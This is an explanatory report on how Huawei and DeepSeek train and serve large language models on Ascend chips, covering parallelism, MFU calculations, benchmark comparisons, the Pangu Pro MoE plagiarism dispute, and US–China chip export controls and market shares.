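Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 207 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips using MindSpore and CANN. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained its successor, PanGu-Σ, which has 1.085 trillion parameters, on only 512 chips. They estimated that a model of this size would normally need more than 1,000 chips just to have enough memory. To make it fit, they kept some of the data structures used in training in the servers' ordinary memory, and they limited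 the resulting slowdown by updating only the experts in use. The cluster processed about 69,900 tokens per second. At that speed, training on 329 billion tokens would take 54 days, but the run took about 100, so the chips probably spent much of the time stopped or running more slowly. Huawei also uses the Pangu name for other kinds of model, including the forecasting model Pangu-Weather, which it trained on Nvidia GPUs.

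### Pangu Ultra

By 2025 Huawei was training on a much larger scale. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a dense model, which uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. The team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as PanGu-Σ, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, the same as the 910B. For this flagship model, Huawei used Megatron, an open-source library that Nvidia originally wrote for its own GPUs, instead of MindSpore. Huawei's MindSpeed software adapts Megatron to Ascend.

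The cluster held 128 copies of the model, each spread across 64 chips and trained on different text. The team split the model's 94 layers into eight consecutive stages and divided the matrices in each stage among the eight chips of one server, where the links are fastest.

Stages cause idle time, as on an assembly line: the last stage has nothing to do at the start of a batch, and the first has nothing to do in the middle, while it waits for results to come back. If there are p stages and the batch is split into n portions, the idle share is

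idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

For most of the run, a batch contained 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each copy, so the idle share would have been 7/(7 + 16), about 30%. The team instead gave each chip six small groups of layers from different parts of the model rather than one large group. Each portion then passed through the chips six times in shorter steps, which reduced the idle share to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

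With this arrangement the cluster reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 43%. MFU is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to adjust it. Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters, so it needs about 810 billion operations per token, or about 1.07 × 10²⁵ for all 13.2 trillion tokens. If each chip has the 910B's peak speed of 320 trillion operations per second, 8,192 of them would need about 110 days at an MFU of 43%.

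The team raised the MFU to 52%, which would cut the training time to about 91 days. It split large matrix multiplications into pieces so the chips could send one piece while calculating the next. It also merged series of small operations into single kernels, so the chips access memory less often. A new attention kernel used a small fixed template instead of building a large table of which tokens may influence which others.

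Deep models also tend to have sudden jumps in error during training, which can do lasting damage. To prevent them, the team added extra normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in each layer within a steady range, and started the parameters from smaller random values. The team reports no such jumps in the entire run.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but it is harder to spread over many chips. Each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and chips with frequently used experts get more work than the rest. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token.

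The team chose the model's shape with a simulator that estimated the speed of about 10,000 configurations on the 910B. The chosen configuration has 61 layers. Most of them have 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one expert that all tokens share. The design is very close to that of DeepSeek-V3. The simulator somewhat underestimated training time, predicting 15.5 seconds for a training pass on about 6,000 chips that took 17.2.

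The team divided the layers into 16 stages, split the matrices outside the experts across eight chips, and distributed the experts across 32 chips. The MFU was initially 18.9%. The paper gives the improvements relative to this baseline, and the middle rows of the table are calculated from them.

| Cumulative change | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculate fewer intermediate results, and move others to the servers' memory | 21.9% |
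| Exchange data while calculating | 24.3% |
| Reduce waiting for the servers' CPUs | 28.2% |
| Merge small operations into single kernels | 30.0% |

All of these changes reduce time spent on work other than the model's own arithmetic. The third fixed a delay in the ordinary processors that issue instructions to the Ascend chips, and it gained about as much as the memory changes. To reduce traffic between servers, the team first copied tokens across the slower links between them, then sent the tokens to the right experts within each server. It also moved experts between chips during training as the number of tokens each expert received changed.

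Throughput rose from 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips to 1.46 million on about 6,000. Throughput per chip rose from 153 to 243 tokens per second, or about 60%, which agrees with the rise in MFU. However, the six-operations rule gives 6 × 39 billion × 243, or 57 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 18% of the 910B's peak rather than 30%. The rule leaves out the attention calculation, which takes many operations in this design and grows with the length of the text. This omission probably explains most of the difference, and it means that MFU figures from different papers are comparable only if they count the same operations.

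Huawei compared both models with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
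| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.0 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 135 billion | 39 billion |

The three models score about the same. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest difference there is less than half a question. Pangu Ultra needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token as R1 to get similar results, while the mixture-of-experts model needs only slightly more than R1.

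Some of Huawei's other scores are doubtful measures of ability. Huawei reports that Pangu Ultra, before its final tuning, scored 97% on the harder part of RACE, a reading test, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V3 and 57% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On DROP, another reading test, Pangu Ultra scored 61% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 89%. Gaps this wide are more likely to come from differences in how Huawei ran the tests, or from test questions in the training data, than from differences in reading skill.

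### What MFU leaves out

An MFU of 52% is high, but the 910B's peak is fairly low. At 52%, a 910B performs about 166 trillion useful operations per second, which an H100 reaches at an MFU of 17%. MFU measures how well engineers use the chips they have, so a company choosing between Ascend and Nvidia would care more about training time and cost. MFU also leaves out electricity, the engineers' time and, usually, the hours when the cluster is down.

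Huawei employees wrote both papers. They could ask colleagues to fix a kernel, and they fitted the model to the hardware. Another company with an existing model and a few engineers should expect a lower MFU, at least at first. The papers are still good evidence that Ascend clusters can finish very long training runs, provided that the models were really trained from scratch. Critics disputed whether a third Pangu model was.

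### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. According to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. Its 64 experts form eight groups, and each token uses one expert from every group. If each group has its own chip, all the chips get the same amount of work. Huawei released the model openly on 30 June 2025, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported.

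Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a dense model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of a finished dense model into the experts of a larger one and continues training. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence.

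Their test uses the four attention matrices in each layer. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of its entries, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between models, where 1 means an identical pattern. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found a strong likeness between an older Qwen mixture-of-experts model and the dense model that Alibaba had openly upcycled to make it.

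The two disputed models also have the same number of layers, the same width and the same number of attention heads, so Huawei could have copied the attention matrices without resizing them. Huawei's paper, however, attributes the choice of this shape to its having performed best in simulations of the Ascend hardware.

The main weakness of the test is that it reduces matrices with millions of entries to one number each. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate even if the models are unrelated. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, tried the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, none of which included Pangu. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it found 75% of the related pairs. They warned that statistics of this kind may produce false positives. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*,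 found that the method was right 99.6% of the time on a different set of models. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore serious evidence of a connection, but not proof. Both groups prefer to compare the weights themselves, which are less likely to match by chance.

Critics also found a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to Zhang (2025). This shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which the licence may well allow, but not that it copied trained parameters. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared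 from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

Then an anonymous author posted *盘古之殇* under the name hw-whistleblower (2025). The author claimed to work on Pangu at the lab and gave details of its managers and working conditions as proof. The account alleges that another team in the lab took Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, added layers, trained it further and presented it as an improved version of an earlier 135-billion-parameter Pangu. It also describes failed training runs, including one of a 230-billion-parameter dense model, while competitors using GPUs pulled ahead. The details make it plausible that the author worked there, but they do not confirm the allegations.

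Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. Early checkpoints or training logs could show whether the model began with random parameters, but no outside body is known to have examined Huawei's. Wang Yunhe, who headed the lab and the Pangu models, left in March 2026 to found a start-up. DIGITIMES reported in *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* that his departure drew new attention to the dispute, but did not say the dispute was why he left.

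Even if HonestAGI is right, Huawei would still have trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend for a long time, but the model would owe part of its ability to Alibaba's earlier training. That would make it poor evidence that Ascend can produce a competitive model from scratch. HonestAGI's paper did not make this accusation against Pangu Ultra or Pangu Ultra MoE.

### Models from other developers

Training runs by other companies are a better test of whether Ascend works for developers outside Huawei. The Chinese developer Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend servers with MindSpore. The speech and language company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Ascend clusters that it built with Huawei. Both companies are on the Entity List, so they have a stronger reason than most to put up with less mature software. Both also worked closely with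 Huawei. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. These examples make it likely that other companies can train models on Ascend with Huawei's help, but they are weaker evidence that a company could train the largest models without it.

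## DeepSeek's move to Ascend and Nvidia's place in China

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, is the best-known developer outside Huawei to have tried to replace Nvidia chips with Ascend ones. It trained its early models on Nvidia hardware. Its engineers have a reputation for very efficient low-level code, so any trouble it has with Ascend is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill.

### From R2 to V4

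DeepSeek's first attempt to train a model on Ascend failed, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people. According to the newspaper, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after the success of R1, and the company tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips had problems with stability, slow links between chips and weaker software. Huawei had by then completed training runs for its Pangu models on Ascend, but it had designed those models to suit the hardware.

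DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, and this time Huawei had prepared for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and Huawei's whole SuperPoD range could run V4 on the first day. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to tune its software, but not Nvidia or AMD. V4 still runs on Nvidia chips because DeepSeek published it in standard formats.

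Huawei's chip production also affects DeepSeek's prices. Fortune (2026) reported that a million output tokens from V4-Pro, the larger version, cost $3.48 at launch, compared with $25 to $30 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek expected to cut the price further once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s.

### The Inner Mongolia order and V5

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026). DeepSeek has not completed the installation. At 0.51 of an H100 each, the chips would equal about 81,000 H100s. DeepSeek eventually wants to expand the site to about a gigawatt, and these chips would make up only part of it.

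The order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei has other customers to supply. 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that Huawei may need more than a year to deliver all the chips. As of September, DeepSeek had no plans to train models on them.

By November that seemed to have changed. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or the reports may come from people who know different parts of its plans. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two unnamed people who say DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips.

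Huawei's Eric Xu told journalists in September that SuperPoDs using the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year, according to a transcript in Jiemian's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. He said the training results so far were very good and that he expected many models to train on these machines from 2027. But Huawei sells the machines, and nobody has published measurements of a large training run on the 950DT. If DeepSeek does train V5 on it, that will be a much better test than Pangu, because DeepSeek has already tried Ascend once and gone back to Nvidia.

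### DeepInfer

The evidence for inference is firmer. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers. On 1 December DeepSeek added the production code for running V4.1 Flash, one of its cheaper models, on the Ascend 950. The code covers the kernels, communication between chips, memory management and scheduling. Other companies can use it freely, so they can start from a working system instead of tuning one themselves.

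DeepSeek also published figures from two hours of real traffic on Ascend. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second. That is fast for the user, but it does not measure a chip's total output, because a chip serves many users at once.

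Caching explains much of the short wait. When a prompt begins with text the system has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the system can reuse the stored results and run prefill only on the new part. It reused stored results for most of the input tokens in the snapshot. Without caching, the system would have to prefill about 350,000 tokens per second to produce an answer to a 98,000-token prompt in 277 milliseconds.

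Chu (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek calculated each card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT would take about seven weeks to bring in $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for it. But this is revenue before the cost of servers, electricity and staff, and it assumes the chip is always as busy as in those two hours.

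The figure is also a poor basis for comparing Ascend with Nvidia. It depends on DeepSeek's prices, so doubling them would double the chip's revenue for the same work. Long, mostly cached prompts can also raise revenue per hour, because customers pay for cached tokens, though at a lower rate, and the chip barely has to process them. An Nvidia system serving shorter prompts, or running at another company's prices, could earn more or less for reasons unrelated to the hardware. A fair test would run the same model on both chips with the same requests and prices. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so outside developers could now do this for V4.1 Flash.

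### What Washington and Beijing allowed

Nvidia's main product for China at the start of 2025 was the H20, which it had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so it is weak for training and good for decode. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring licences, then agreed in July to grant some. By late August a few Chinese customers had licences but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia and the US government had also not finalised an agreement to give the government 15% of the revenue.

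By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reported.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The chip matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory. BIS changed its licensing policy in January, and from February the US government allowed small quantities to go to some Chinese customers. But Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips by the time the US eased its restrictions, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

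The two governments' conditions also conflicted. Washington required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to restrict Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any H200s. Some arrived later, but in the quarter to 26 July, shipments under the US licences brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to Huxiu. Even at $20,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 45,000 H200s. Nvidia could not sell all the chips that Washington had approved, and it left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its forecast for the next quarter.

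### Whether Huawei has overtaken Nvidia

At the September briefing, Xu said Ascend should already have passed Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect. He added that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Huawei did not publish its figures or method.

Nvidia was still ahead of Huawei in China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. The table is based on IDC's figures as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

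| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Share | Same period of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | more than 300,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | – | 7% | – |
| Cambricon | – | 5% | – |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | – | 4% | – |
| Hygon | – | 3% | – |

Xu and IDC could both be right. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% in a year while Huawei's rose by up to 90%, so Huawei could have moved ahead in the third quarter. Huawei may also count only the sales it can observe. IDC's figures support the higher estimates of Huawei's production, since IDC's count for the first half of 2025 alone exceeds Kessler's maximum of 200,000 for the whole year.

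Nvidia's 678,000 chips are harder to explain, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the spring that its share in China had "dropped to zero", and its reported H200 sales are far too small to account for them. IDC does not say which products it counted or whether they include the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). The total could include weaker cards that need no licence, older stock held by resellers, or smuggled chips.

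IDC's count gives Nvidia a small lead in units but does not show which company supplied more computing power, because that also depends on the mix of products. Nvidia's chips would equal 678,000 H100s if they all had the speed of an H200, but only about 100,000 if they were all H20s. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal between 290,000 and 450,000 H100s, depending on the split between 950s and 910Cs.

Forecasts point to a shift from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, but they define the market differently. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI GPU market in 2024 and that its share could fall to about 8% in the coming years. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply about 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030, and an estimate that they will sell about $21 billion of chips in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion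 to about $12 billion this year, which would be over half of that $21 billion.

### Prices and the remaining demand for Nvidia

Huawei has raised its prices sharply. It told customers that the 950DT would cost 60% more because components were scarce, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Reuters reported that quoted prices rose 20% to 50% over two months, according to Huxiu. The figures may differ because the quotes were for different customers or dates. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000.

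Part of the 950DT's price increase covers the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei could not pass that cost on so easily if customers had enough alternatives. Higher chip prices may also make it harder for DeepSeek to cut the price of V4-Pro.

Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train mostly on Nvidia chips and rely more on Chinese chips for inference, according to The Straits Times. Some of the Nvidia chips date from before the controls. Smugglers also bring in the newest ones, though Bloomberg describes the quantities as modest. Others are in foreign data centres. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, again citing unnamed people, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. Renting chips there did not require a US licence until the remote-access rule of November 2026. There is no reliable public count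 of smuggled or rented chips, so market-share figures for China may understate how much Chinese developers depend on Nvidia.

### Sales outside China

Huawei sells few Ascend chips abroad. Bloomberg reported that the company was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Xu said that Huawei had supplied very small numbers to a few unnamed countries and had no plan for a general expansion because it could not yet meet demand at home.

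On 1 December TechNode reported that Huawei Cloud had brought an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets. By renting out computing power, Huawei can gain foreign customers while keeping its scarce chips, which it could use for Chinese customers instead if foreign demand were low. A foreign company that rents them may still face legal risk, since BIS's May 2025 guidance covers using Ascend chips as well as buying them.

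### Do the controls help Huawei?

Huang argues that US policy has "already largely backfired". He said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and that the controls forced it to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, which is a reason for some caution about his estimates. But other evidence supports part of his argument. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed orders with Huawei.

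The effect on software may matter more than the lost sales. Nvidia warned investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping competitors build up their customers and developers, and DeepSeek is a clear example. It has published a version of DeepGEMM, its matrix-multiplication library, for Ascend, and Huxiu reports that developers can now use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips. Through DeepGEMM and DeepInfer, Huawei is getting code that some of China's best engineers wrote and tested on real traffic. Code that already works on Ascend will remain useful even if Nvidia returns. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit, says leading Chinese labs care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

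Defenders of the controls answer that Huawei cannot make enough chips to benefit from this demand. Their best evidence is Epoch AI's estimate, which puts Huawei's computing power for 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's own statements also point to a shortage. Xu said its sales depend on supply rather than promotion, and he expects global supply to catch up with demand only around 2029, perhaps later in China. In August Liang reported that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

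This scarcity also weakens the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would hold Huawei back. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H200 will often gain computing power without buying fewer Ascends. Half a million H200s would provide about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s, while all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would equal 880,000 H100s. China would have much more computing power, while Huawei might sell just as many chips.

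Huawei would probably have to charge less for its chips, however. Without much competition from Nvidia, it can raise prices and use the revenue to pay for new designs and help its suppliers expand. Huawei cannot easily buy the foreign tools and memory that the United States restricts, but it can pay for more Chinese memory production and for engineers to improve CANN. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how quickly Chinese suppliers can turn Huawei's revenue into more chips. If they remain short of equipment for years, Huawei will benefit mostly in software, but if they expand quickly, it will have both the chips and customers who already know how to use them.

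Both sides' main claims can be true because they concern different rules. The controls on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers and better software, while the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell. Washington could loosen the controls on Nvidia's chips and keep the others, as it partly did with the H200. But it can no longer restore Nvidia's position on its own, because Beijing was turning companies away from Nvidia even when US licences were available. Huang may be right that the controls caused this, but removing them would not necessarily make Beijing stop.
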